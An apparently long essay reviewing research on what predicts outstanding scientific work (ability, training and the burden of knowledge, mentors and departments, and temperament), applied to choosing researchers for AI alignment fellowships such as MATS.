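Talent does not necessarily explain the differences that practice leaves unexplained. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, cite an average correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science, so ability accounts for about 4% of the variance in achievement. Most of that evidence relies on self-reported achievements, so the true figure may be higher. Wai and Brown also point out that education develops cognitive abilities, so a high test score partly reflects earlier training.

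*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of how doctors gain and keep their skills, makes a stronger case for training. It argues that general aptitude tests are poor at predicting expert performance and that experience is important. But medical schools select applicants partly on tests and grades, so range restriction would weaken the correlation between test scores and performance even if aptitude mattered a great deal.

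*A theory of the skill-performance relationship* rejects the comparison of percentages, because talent and practice multiply each other's effects. On this account, practice can't make up for having no talent and, by the same logic, talent can't make up for knowing nothing about the subject. This supports a weaker version of the training view, in which a researcher needs a certain amount of knowledge but training beyond that doesn't reliably distinguish the best researchers.

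### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones has a different argument for training, based on how much there is to learn. In *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones, 2010), he points out that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, and that the frontier keeps advancing. The number of journal articles published each year has grown by about 5.5% annually, doubling every 13 years, so someone who can absorb only a fixed number of papers will know a shrinking share of them. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge, and he expects newcomers to respond by training for longer and specialising. Specialists must then work in teams to cover the same range of knowledge.

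His evidence on age fits this. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work rose by about six years, and the age at which great inventors made their breakthroughs rose by about five. Roughly half of the increase came about because scientists as a whole were getting older. The rest came from a steep fall in great achievements by people in their twenties and early thirties.

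Ordinary inventors show a similar trend. Among 6,541 American patent holders, the average age at first patent was 31, and it rose by about one year between 1985 and 1999, or 6.6 years per century.

Longer training seems to be part of the cause. Three-quarters of the laureates who did their prize-winning work before 1900 had a doctorate by age 25, compared with one-fifth of those who did it after 1980. The two world wars provide a rough natural experiment, since they interrupted many young scientists' education for reasons unrelated to ability. Those scientists finished their degrees and made their great discoveries unusually late, as Jones would expect if they had to make up the lost training first.

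The evidence on teams is even more consistent. Average team size grew by 15–20% per decade, and it rose in 170 of 171 subfields of science and engineering. By 2005 more than 80% of papers in these subjects had several authors. Inventors working alone became less likely to switch technical fields between patents, while inventors in teams switched as often as before. Among science and engineering papers from 1995 to 2005, 1.21% of those by teams received at least 100 citations, compared with 0.28% of those by single authors. Some of this advantage may come from larger budgets, or from having more authors to publicise the paper.

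This argument describes whole fields, which makes it weaker as a guide to selecting individuals. The year explains only about 3% of the variance in laureates' ages at their great achievement, and under 1% of the variance in age at first patent. At any one time, some people reach the frontier many years before others. Jones's results suggest how much training a typical newcomer will need, but they don't show that the person with the most training will contribute the most.

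### Is alignment too young for this to apply?

Jones's data include an exception that resembles a young field. Physics laureates earned doctorates and did their prize-winning work at increasingly young ages while physicists were developing quantum mechanics, between about 1900 and the late 1920s. Both ages rose again once the theory was established. In the other Nobel sciences, they kept rising throughout. Jones suggests that a scientific revolution can temporarily reduce what a newcomer has to learn, because some of the old knowledge no longer matters. His other example is the early internet, when people with relatively little technical training had important ideas.

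In some areas of alignment research, a newcomer can probably read most of the work on a narrow topic, such as testing models for deception, far more quickly than a biologist can master cancer biology. Knowledge can also go out of date quickly. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are understandable as they are, people who spent years learning to untangle them trained partly for the wrong problem, and newcomers have less to unlearn.

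But alignment also depends on older subjects. Proving theorems about debate takes a lot of theoretical computer science, and training a language model from scratch takes a lot of engineering. Alignment adds new questions to machine learning without replacing it, whereas quantum mechanics replaced part of what physics students had to learn.

Some evidence suggests that the burden of knowledge is growing in machine learning too. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined 5,186 papers from long-standing AI journals and conferences, along with 1,422 prominent preprints. Authors and references per paper both increased between 1983 and 2023, and did so faster among the preprints. A reader replied that researchers may instead be collaborating more because they face more pressure to publish. The writer agreed that the original wording was too strong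 and called the result weak evidence. The post also notes that the burden would not hold back an AI system that could read every relevant paper at once. Researchers who work with such systems may avoid part of the burden too.

The most plausible conclusion is that newcomers can reach the frontier of alignment itself quickly if they already know the neighbouring subject their project relies on. For someone choosing researchers, a background in machine learning or theoretical computer science would then be a more useful signal than years spent on alignment.

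### Educational dose

Jones's data can't show whether more training helps people of similar ability. Wai and colleagues (2010) tried to answer this in an SMPY study, *Achievement in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM)*. They followed 1,467 people who had been in the top 0.5% for mathematical ability at 13. They counted the science and mathematics opportunities beyond the norm that each person had before university, and called the total an educational dose. Over the next 25 years, people with a higher dose were more likely to earn doctorates in science and technology, and to have other achievements such as publications, patents and tenure.

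Wai and colleagues found the same pattern among 714 graduate students at top American science and engineering programmes, whom they followed for ten years from 1992. The most successful students had received more advanced opportunities as teenagers.

SMPY's directors, Lubinski and Benbow, interpret this as a causal effect and write that a large enough dose of educational interventions makes exceptional careers more likely. The studies can't establish this, because nobody assigned the doses at random. A 14-year-old who loves mathematics will seek out harder courses and competitions, and might have become a mathematician without them. Ambitious parents and good schools could also raise both the dose and the later achievements. Even within the top 0.5%, the most able students may have received more opportunities, and their ability could explain some of the difference.

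In another SMPY study, *Mathematically Facile Adolescents with Math-Science Aspirations*, Webb, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,110 people in the top 1% who planned to study mathematics or science at university. Their school experiences, abilities and interests all predicted whether they finished with a degree in those subjects.

The results for the graduate students partly answer the objection, because all of them were highly motivated and dose still made a difference. But some may have become interested earlier than others, and an earlier interest would raise the dose. A fairer test would offer places on an advanced course by lottery and follow winners and losers for decades. Until someone runs that test, a high dose is a good reason to expect more of an applicant but a weaker reason to fund more courses.

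### What alignment researchers have studied

Some of the best recent figures on education in the field describe people trying to enter it. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) covers the program's last five completed application rounds. Between the sixth cohort and the ninth, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. Only about 2% had not been to college.

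MATS's commentary describes a slow trend towards less formally qualified applicants, which is the opposite of what these figures show. That description may be based on the tenth cohort, where the doctoral share appears to drop to 8%. But the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop is probably due to missing data. The figures cover only who applies, so they don't show whether applicants with doctorates do better research.

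MATS's scoring formula for its tenth cohort shows how much one important selector valued relevant experience. For applicants to its empirical track, who would run experiments on models, MATS based 50% of the total score on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Of the 35% for technical skills, machine-learning engineering made up 17.5 percentage points, software engineering 10.5 and mathematics 7.

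MATS then adjusted the research score for relevance. It left the score unchanged if the applicant's experience was directly related to the projects they applied for, multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in an adjacent area, and multiplied it by 0.6 if the experience was distant. Suppose a biologist scores 90 out of 100 for research skills, but her experience is distant from the project. Her score falls to 54, below that of a much weaker researcher who scores 55 and has direct experience. The adjustment lowers her overall score by 18 points, which is more than the maximum for soft skills.

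These weights are MATS's judgements, not estimates of what predicts good work. If the burden of knowledge in alignment is light, a strong researcher from another field could catch up within months, and a 40% penalty is too harsh. If it's heavy, she might spend most of a ten-week fellowship learning the basics.

MATS also doubts that a simple list of an applicant's previous AI safety activities is very useful, and suggests asking how deeply the applicant was involved instead. That fits Ericsson's view that what people did matters more than how long they spent around the subject. An applicant's publication record has been a more consistent signal.

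Some influential people in alignment had little formal education. Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university, and Chris Olah, who helped to found modern interpretability, has no university degree. A degree therefore isn't necessary, but we don't know how often people without one succeed, because nobody has counted those who tried and failed. These cases also don't count much against training itself, since Olah spent several years in Google's AI research group before his work on circuits, learning alongside some of the field's most experienced researchers.

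## The case for mentors and research surroundings

Chris Olah's years at Google could also support the view that newcomers become good researchers mainly by working closely with people who already are. If that view is right, a fellowship should pay less attention to which applicants it admits and more to whom they work for, and an employer should look closely at where applicants trained.

### Laureates who trained laureates

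The best-known evidence for this view is the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's study of American Nobel laureates, *Scientific Elite* (1977). Of 92 laureates, 48 had worked as graduate students or assistants under someone who also won a Nobel Prize. The physicist Ernest Rutherford alone mentored 11 laureates. The laureates Zuckerman interviewed gave little weight to the facts and techniques they had learned from these mentors. They said they had mostly learned how high to set their standards, how an excellent scientist thinks, and which problems are worth attacking.

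Very few scientists work under a laureate, so 48 out of 92 is far more than chance would produce. The figure may still overstate the mentors' influence. A commenter on *Teaching the Unteachable*, a LessWrong post, points out that there were few great laboratories before the Second World War. A physics student at an elite university in 1930 might have found it hard to avoid studying under a laureate.

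Longer academic lineages are weaker evidence that mentors matter than shorter ones. *The Nobel family* (Tol, 2024) found that 696 of the 727 laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics belong to a single academic family tree. Most of them descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a professor in seventeenth-century Basel. According to LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024), Stupanus argued against empirical evidence, so he is unlikely to have taught the methods that later won the prizes. Many scientists who never won a prize probably descend from him too.

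LSE also reports that students often won the prize before their professors did, so the professor's prize can't have helped them. Among people whose work deserves a Nobel, those who studied under a laureate are less likely to win, although studying under one presumably improves the chance of being considered. This could be collider bias. If a famous supervisor helps people become serious candidates, those who became candidates without one probably did stronger work.

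Zuckerman thought teaching was only part of the explanation, because eminent scientists and promising students also sought each other out. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg call this process "bilateral associative selection" in *Social stratification in science*, and examine the British scientific elite to see whether it was peculiar to the United States.

### What a mentor might provide

A mentor could help a student in several ways, and it matters a great deal which of them is at work.

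Mentors can pass on tacit skills, which are hard to write down. An experienced researcher may know how to turn a vague worry into a question that an experiment can answer, or how to reply to a hostile reviewer, without being able to state a rule for it. Students learn these skills by watching and being corrected. Brian Uzzi, who studies scientific careers, told Kellogg Insight that mentors pass on this knowledge best face to face, and that he worried about the effect of remote work.

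Research taste is probably partly tacit too, and a mentor may be especially useful for learning it because it can otherwise take years to find out whether a problem was a good choice. A supervisor who rejects nine of a student's ten ideas and explains why can give that feedback in an afternoon, though it is only as good as the supervisor's own taste.

A mentor can also give a student a good problem and the equipment and money to work on it. The student may then produce excellent work without learning how to find the next problem.

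A mentor's reputation can also help a student's career. The commenter on *Teaching the Unteachable* lists what a laureate's student gets besides instruction: a strong recommendation, valuable contacts, freedom from teaching, and priority for their applications. None of this makes the student a better scientist, and much of it only decides which of several good candidates gets a job. A charity that wants more good alignment research would therefore gain far more from mentors who teach skill than from those who only help students advance their careers.

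These explanations lead to different predictions. Skill learned from a mentor should remain useful after the mentor has gone, including on new topics. An inherited problem should help only while the student works on it, and the benefit of a mentor's influence should fade once the mentor can no longer use it.

One person doesn't have to provide all of these things. *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success* (Setiono, Ho and Lambert, 2026) analysed the mentors of early-career scientists who held development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. Research mentors were associated with publications and grants, while career advice and personal support more often came from coaches, sponsors and people who made introductions. The awardees reported these outcomes themselves, and people who are doing well may find it easier to attract mentors.

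Research surroundings are harder to study than individual mentors. *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (National Academies, 2019) found no valid way to measure how good a department's culture of mentorship is for its students. Most existing questionnaires ask students about their own mentor. Researchers therefore tend to compare surroundings by the citations or prizes of the people in them, which may have little to do with how well those people teach.

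### Do successful mentors have successful students?

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. Its outcome measure was the number of students each went on to train. It compared the real academic family tree with 1,000 random ones, which kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom.

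Students of prolific mentors (those who trained at least ten students in all) trained more students than expected from the random trees only if they studied with the mentor in the first third of the mentor's career. Those early students trained 29% more than expected, while those who came in the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of mentors who trained only one or two people trained 37% more than expected, regardless of when in the mentor's career they came. These results suggest that mentors don't simply pass on their own success.

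Perhaps successful mentors give each student less time as they get busier. If so, a less famous supervisor with more time may be the better choice. But Malmgren and colleagues point out that ambitious students might also seek out rising mathematicians, while less ambitious ones choose established names. The number of students trained is also an odd measure of success, since a mathematician who does brilliant work in a company may train nobody. It is correlated with more conventional measures, though. Mathematicians with more students also published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained far more students than non-members.

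Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried more carefully to compare similar students. They followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors who had nearly the same record on 11 measures, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who trained with that mentor before the prize could not have been attracted by it, so in principle all the mentors in a group should have drawn students of similar talent.

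The table compares protégés of future prizewinners with protégés of the other mentors. The adjusted figures are odds ratios, which can be read roughly as "times as likely" for outcomes this rare. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors.

| Outcome for the protégé | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 times as likely | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
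| Joins the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 times as likely | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Becomes a "superstar" (both of these, plus citations in the top quarter of the field) | 5.4 times as likely | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The adjustment accounts for factors such as the protégé's own citations, university and co-authors. It may remove some of mentoring's real effect, because good mentoring could be why a protégé's work attracts citations. Even after the adjustment, the advantage for prizes is clear, but the advantages for Academy membership and superstardom only just exceed what chance could produce.

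Ma and colleagues report that their models explain 34–44% of the variance in protégés' success. Most of this comes from variables other than whether the mentor would later win a prize, which added only about one percentage point (for example, from 34% to 35% when predicting protégés' prizes). Having such a mentor may double someone's odds of winning a prize but still be a weak predictor of who will win one, because few people have such mentors and few win prizes.

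Several checks suggest that the two sets of protégés started out equally able. Their first jobs were at universities of similar rank, and a sample with IQ data showed no difference. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' protégés had fewer citations than the others, 28 a year against 37, before overtaking them. If the future prizewinners had simply picked the strongest students, we would expect their protégés to have led early on.

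The best students could still have chosen the future winners, because scientists often recognize extraordinary work long before a prize committee does. But the results were almost the same for protégés who graduated at least ten years before the prize, when it must have been harder to foresee. A more awkward possibility is that a brilliant student sometimes does much of the work that wins the mentor's prize, in which case the student's talent explains the mentor's success, rather than the reverse.

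Protégés in the study were more successful if they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. This fits the idea that mentors passed on a transferable skill better than the idea that they passed on a research problem, though the most able students may also be the most inclined to work independently. The mentor's influence probably matters too. Existing members of the National Academy choose the new ones, and protégés whose mentor was a member had about 2.1 times the odds of being elected.

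Other work suggests that learning from several people helps. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as both graduate students and postdocs. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more, and people who combined ideas from both mentors were more successful. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists and found that students did better with several supervisors than with one. Students whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none. A programme looking for rare outstanding researchers might accept that risk.

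### One paper with a top scientist

Brief contact with an excellent researcher might also help. Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, identified 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They compared those who had coauthored a paper with a top scientist (someone in the most-cited 5% of the discipline) in their first three years to those who had not.

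Early in their careers, most of these researchers were outside the top tenth for publications, citations and the prestige of their institutions. Within this group, 27.2% of those with a top co-author were top scientists 20 years into their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Among researchers in the top tenth on all three measures, a top co-author made no difference, and more than three-quarters became top scientists either way.

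Li and colleagues then matched pairs of researchers with similar early records, except that only one had a top scientist as a co-author. Over 20 years, the one with the top co-author received 18% to 37% more citations on average, depending on the discipline. That researcher also later wrote with more top scientists, so part of the advantage may come from a growing network. In models covering all the researchers, the odds ratio for becoming a top scientist was only 1.14 to 1.19 after controlling for the early record.

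The sample includes only people who published for at least 20 years, so the study can't show whether a top co-author helps people stay in research or pushes some of them out. The matching also couldn't account for what a top scientist notices when meeting a student, such as whether the student asks good questions. Li and colleagues accept that top scientists may attract the best students, but they think the collaboration itself is the more likely cause because the pattern is so consistent. That argument is weak, since top scientists presumably prefer good students in every discipline.

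*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) found that over 95% of prominent researchers in several fields had at least one of four early advantages, one of which was a prominent co-author. The study had no comparison group of researchers who didn't become prominent, so we don't know how many others had the same advantages without becoming prominent.

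Most of this evidence comes from universities, whereas much alignment research happens in companies. Maeki, Mejia and Kajikawa (2020), in *Collaborative Patterns, Productivity, and Research Impact in the Careers of Star Researchers*, studied inventors at a Japanese semiconductor company and classed 139 of them as stars because they had many patents, some of them very influential. The stars had worked with more high-achieving colleagues than other inventors had. But each star had at least 72 patents, and so had more chances to work with colleagues of every kind.

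### Do good mentors just attract good students?

All of these studies face the same objection. Excellent mentors can choose among many applicants and will choose the best, so their students would succeed even if the mentors taught them nothing.

Van Ours and Ridder, in *Fast Track or Failure*, studied graduate students in economics at three Dutch universities. Students with more productive supervisors were more likely to finish and less likely to drop out. But the difference seemed to come entirely from productive supervisors attracting and selecting better students, and having an active researcher as a supervisor had no detectable effect. Mentors could still matter for doing important research, which is a much higher standard than finishing a degree.

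The cleanest test would assign students to mentors at random, but universities are unwilling to do this. Some historical cases are rough substitutes, because students or colleagues lost eminent scientists for reasons unrelated to the students' own talent.

### When the professors were dismissed

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals to estimate how much the quality of a mathematics department affects its doctoral students. Within two years, 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Those 41 accounted for 47% of all 224 professors' citation-weighted publications.

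Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost 10 of its 17 professors, while Munich and several others lost none. The departments that lost professors could not quickly replace them. Waldinger measured a department's quality by averaging its professors' citations per year. He then compared the change in students' results at departments that had lost professors with the change elsewhere. Because each department serves as its own baseline, the estimate isn't distorted by Göttingen's students having always done better than most.

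The data cover all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938 and whose records survive in the sample, with careers that in some cases ran into the 1980s. Waldinger found that an increase of one standard deviation in a department's quality, a typical-sized gap between departments, had these effects:

- The chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points, against an average of 24%.
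- The chance of becoming a full professor rose by 10 points, against an average of 19%.
- The chance of ever being cited rose by 16 points, against an average of 30%.
- Lifetime citations rose by 6.3, against an average of 11.

These large effects are the best evidence that surroundings matter. Losing a professor is disruptive in itself, but the dismissals raised average quality at some departments, such as Bonn, where the dismissed professor had a weaker record than the rest. This helps separate the effect of quality from the effect of disruption. The results also held when Waldinger left out Jewish students, whom the regime was persecuting directly. However, students often moved between universities, so the estimates would be too high if the most able students began to avoid the worst-affected departments.

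Waldinger measured the average quality of a department's professors, so the effect he found includes lectures, seminars and conversations with other faculty as well as supervision. Supervisors probably account for part of it, since according to Times Higher Education, he found that the students whose careers suffered most had been supervised by highly cited professors. The study can't show how supervisors helped, because an exiled professor stopped teaching a student, suggesting problems and recommending the student for German chairs all at once.

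Surroundings may matter less for experienced researchers. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study based on the same dismissals, found that the output of established professors was not affected by the quality of their local department, but was affected by the quality of their co-authors. An AI company may therefore have more reason to worry about who sits near its newest researchers than near its most senior ones.

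### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used sudden deaths in a similar way. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, at an average age of 57, and followed 5,267 of their co-authors in American medical schools. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5–8% relative to that of similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive, and it did not recover.

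Azoulay and colleagues say explicitly that this isn't evidence about mentors, though it is sometimes taken that way. Most of the co-authors they studied were established scientists who ran their own laboratories, so the study shows the effect of losing an eminent colleague rather than what a beginner gains from having one.

The stars probably helped their co-authors more through ideas than through influence. If they had mainly helped people win grants, co-authors' output should have fallen more when the star had served on a funding committee, but it didn't. It did fall more for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star, or whose star's work was especially well cited. About 8% of the co-authors had trained under the star, and their output fell no more than that of the others. This is consistent with mentors teaching a skill that their students keep. It is hard to reconcile with former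 students depending on a mentor's continuing favours, though the mentor may already have done the most important favours by then.

Eminent scientists can also hold other people back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Their collaborators published much less in the field afterwards, while the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. These extra articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and often came from people new to the field. A study that follows only a star's students and collaborators would miss this effect.

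### Why the view appeals to alignment researchers

Feedback on alignment projects comes too slowly for newcomers to learn by trial and error which ones are worth doing, so an obvious alternative is to rely on an experienced person's judgement. But there are few such people, and MATS, a mentoring programme, has far more applicants than places. If good mentors improve researchers, the shortage of mentors limits the whole field.

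The same slow feedback makes it harder to know who is a good mentor. Zuckerman's laureates learned their taste from people whose discoveries other scientists had already confirmed, or soon would. An experienced and respected alignment researcher can still be wrong about which problems matter, and will then teach students the same mistake. In a field with few mentors, one such mistake could spread widely. That is a reason to give newcomers more than one mentor and to welcome disagreement between the mentors.

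An employer can treat a well-known supervisor as a good sign whether the supervisor improved the candidate or selected someone who was already good. But a fellowship deciding whether to spend money on better mentors needs evidence that mentors change people. Waldinger's evidence is the strongest, but the students he studied spent about three years on their dissertations, in departments full of mathematicians. The nearest evidence on brief contact is Li and colleagues' comparison of early co-authors, which is much less able to rule out selection. It remains uncertain how much someone can absorb from one supervisor in ten weeks.

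## The case for temperament and motivation

Of two fellows with the same ability, knowledge and mentor, one may abandon a project that the other would have rescued. Some people think temperament, meaning a person's stable habits of interest, effort, independence and persistence, largely decides who does valuable work. If they are right, a fellowship should give less weight to how clever applicants are and more to whether they will still be working hard on alignment after several failures.

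### Roe's scientists and Cox's geniuses

Around 1950 the psychologist Anne Roe studied 64 eminent American scientists, all men. She interviewed each at length about his childhood, education and work, and gave most of them personality tests and an unusually hard intelligence test. Their strongest abilities varied by field, but nearly all were deeply absorbed in their work. They had worked long hours for years, often with few holidays, because there was little they would rather do. Many had discovered as students that they could find things out for themselves, and Roe thought this discovery had often settled their choice of career.

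Many less successful scientists also work at weekends, and Roe did not interview a comparable group of them, so her study can't show that absorption in work set the eminent ones apart.

In 1926 Catharine Cox published a study of 301 historical figures born between 1450 and 1850. She and her colleagues estimated the subjects' childhood IQs from biographies and rated 100 of them on 67 character traits. Cox concluded that high intelligence with great persistence leads to more eminence than the highest intelligence with somewhat less persistence. The correlation between estimated IQ and eminence was only about 0.25.

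The character ratings are hard to trust because the raters knew how each life had turned out. A biographer who knows what Isaac Newton became will describe a boy lost in thought, but if the same boy had become a farmer, his neighbours might have called him idle. Impressions of people can also differ greatly from test results. Gwern's *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists*, a collection of research excerpts, includes a study of 40 architects whose creativity had a correlation of 0.39 with psychologists' ratings of their intelligence, but −0.08 with their scores on an intelligence test. The psychologists may have meant something broader by "intelligent" than the test measured, or they may have been impressed by creative people in general.

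### Personality tests of scientists

Questionnaires at least avoid relying on a biographer's impression. In 1998 the psychologist Gregory Feist published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of research on scientists' personalities since 1950. In a later summary that Gwern quotes, Feist reports that in 26 studies comparing scientists with other people, scientists scored about half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and self-controlled. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of scientists were more conscientious than the average non-scientist. Scientists were also less open to new ideas and experiences (by 0.30 standard deviations) and more introverted (by 0.26).

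*Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*, a set of notes on Feist's results, reports that more creative scientists were more open (by 0.31 standard deviations) and more extraverted (by 0.39) than less creative ones. They also scored half a standard deviation higher on independence and on psychological mindedness, an interest in why people act as they do. Extraversion combines sociability with dominance, the readiness to assert oneself. The difference in extraversion may reflect dominance, since creative people tend to be high in dominance but low in sociability, according to *The Language of Creativity*.

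The second comparison is the relevant one because an alignment fellowship chooses among people who already want to do research. A selector who looks mainly for careful, self-controlled applicants may find people who are suited to science but no more likely than other scientists to be original. Openness is not a strong signal either, with an AUC of about 0.59.

Gwern also quotes studies of motivation. Among 568 biologists, chemists and physicists, commitment to work predicted the number of publications better than any other trait in the study, even after the researchers adjusted for age. Among 196 academic psychologists, those who enjoyed hard work and difficult tasks had more publications and more citations. Competitive psychologists also published more, but other researchers cited them less. A fellowship that rewards competitiveness may therefore get more papers but not more influential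 ones.

Ability doesn't explain all of these patterns. When Ravenna Helson compared creative female mathematicians with less creative ones of similar IQ, observers who didn't know which group each woman was in rated the creative ones as more rebellious and less conventional. But most of this research tested people who were already well into their careers, and success may make someone more confident and less worried about convention.

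Feist and Frank Barron avoided this problem with a 44-year study. Psychologists rated a group of students for intellect and potential at about age 27, and the students took a personality questionnaire at the same time. Feist and Barron compared these results with the creativity of the students' careers, assessed at age 72. Intellect, potential and two personality scales, tolerance and psychological mindedness, together explained a little over a third of the variance. The two personality scales accounted for up to 20 percentage points of this, beyond what intellect and potential explained. That is a large share for a questionnaire to explain four decades later. However, the questionnaire has about 20 scales, and if the researchers chose these two after seeing which worked best, the true figure is lower.

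Roberts, Feist and colleagues reviewed the field again in *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* (2024). They found that creative scientists were high in openness, dominance, ambition and intelligence, and low in agreeableness. But the scientists in these studies mostly worked in the twentieth century, and the reviewers call for tests on people other than older white men. Alignment researchers are generally much younger, and many work in company teams, where being disagreeable may be a greater handicap.

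### Does grit add anything?

In 2007 Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced a measure of persistence called grit, which combines sustained effort with sustained interest in a long-term goal. It quickly became popular in schools and with employers, partly because it seemed to predict success that intelligence tests did not.

Ten years later, Marcus Credé and colleagues pooled 88 samples with nearly 67,000 people and found that grit correlated at about 0.84 with conscientiousness after correcting for measurement error, so the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. Grit's correlation with performance was only about 0.18. The questions about sustained effort did help predict students' grades beyond what conscientiousness predicted, but the questions about sustained interest were less useful.

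Some of grit's reputation comes from misread odds ratios. At West Point, the American military academy, new cadets with unusually high grit had 1.6 to 2 times the odds of completing their first summer of training. But about 95% of all cadets completed it, and doubling the odds raises a 95% chance to only about 97%.

Finishing a summer of training is also very different from choosing a research problem, because a cadet knows what the goal is and that it can be reached. In interpretability, where two leading teams have recently changed direction, someone who never lost interest in the original goal might do less valuable work than someone who lost interest in it.

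### Elite graduate students, 25 years later

The best evidence for temperament comes from a group whose ability and training were already exceptional. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) reports an SMPY study of 714 first- and second-year doctoral students in science, engineering and mathematics at American universities ranked in the top 15 for their subject. SMPY surveyed the students in 1992, when they were about 24 on average. Nearly half were women, because SMPY asked each programme to invite all its female students and the same number of randomly chosen men.

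The students answered questions about their interests, values, working hours and hopes for their lives, and chose words that described them from a list of 300 adjectives. In 2016 and 2017 the researchers searched public records to find out what the students had achieved. They classed someone as a leader for meeting any one of these standards:

- tenure at a major research university
- a senior post in a Fortune 500 company or in government
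- at least 20 patents
- at least 75 publications
- at least $2.75 million in grants from the two main American science funders

They also included eight people with other exceptional careers, one of them an astronaut. In all, 152 people qualified as leaders, which was 26% of the men and 16% of the women. Many of the others had respectable careers in science, and some were leaders in other fields.

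Every student had won a place at an excellent department, and they averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Large differences in ability or training are therefore less likely to explain who became a leader than they would be in the general population. The students also described themselves long before anyone knew how their careers would go, so hindsight couldn't affect their answers as it could affect Cox's ratings.

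Leaders and non-leaders had been much alike as students, but future leaders of both sexes had described themselves as more self-confident and dominant, and as less inclined to feel inferior or seek sympathy. Among the men, future leaders also had stronger scientific interests (by 0.30 standard deviations) and cared more about discovering truth (by 0.27).

These differences are real but small. Suppose a programme had split the men into two halves by the strength of their scientific interests. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the more interested half would have become leaders, compared with about 22% of the other half.

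The future leaders among the men also wanted challenging work and cared more about career success, while the other men put more weight on short hours, free weekends and low stress. The future leaders also cared more about having children. Among the women, the two groups' preferences differed less, although the future leaders were keener to work independently.

The table shows average hours per week.

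| | Men who became leaders | Other men | Women who became leaders | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure in graduate school | 15.3 | 19.2 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Research and study in graduate school | No clear difference | No clear difference | 58.4 | 51.2 |
| Work in their mid-30s | 56.5 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| Hours they would work in an ideal job, asked in their mid-30s | 57.9 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 46.4 |

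The gap in working hours in their mid-30s is one of the largest in the study, at 0.77 standard deviations for men and 0.50 for women. But by then many future leaders were probably young professors working long hours to earn tenure, so their hours may have been partly a result of early success. Hours in graduate school are a better test of whether long hours predict becoming a leader, and there the gaps are smaller. The women's gap in leisure could easily be due to chance.

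Working hours also depend on caring responsibilities, not just temperament. McCabe and colleagues point out that parenthood places heavier demands on women. At 35, 48% of the female leaders had children, compared with 64% of the male leaders. A selector who treated long hours as a sign of commitment would disadvantage people with caring responsibilities, however committed they were.

McCabe and colleagues compared leaders with non-leaders on about 130 scales and questions for each sex. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about six comparisons per sex would look like real differences by chance alone. They acknowledge the problem and rely on the overall pattern instead of any single result. The finding about self-confidence and dominance is among the safest, because it appears in both sexes.

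### Does it show that temperament matters more than ability?

Leaders and non-leaders had similar GRE scores, but McCabe and colleagues reject the conclusion that ability had stopped mattering, because the test was too easy for these students. About 30% of the men got full marks on the quantitative part. *Accomplishments of top science and engineering graduate students after graduate school*, apparently an earlier analysis of the same group, found that quantitative ability helped predict notable accomplishments, alongside scientific and social interests. McCabe and colleagues' study therefore shows that temperament matters among very able people, but not that it matters more than ability.

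Confidence could even be a sign of ability that the test missed. A student who keeps solving problems her classmates can't solve has good reason to feel sure of herself. If so, some of the apparent effect of temperament is due to ability.

The study also complicates the case for training. Leaders and non-leaders did not clearly differ in school experiences such as gifted programmes and skipping grades. But in what seems to be the same group, Wai and colleagues had found that the most successful students received a larger total dose of advanced opportunities. The results may differ because Wai and colleagues ended their study after ten years and added the opportunities together.

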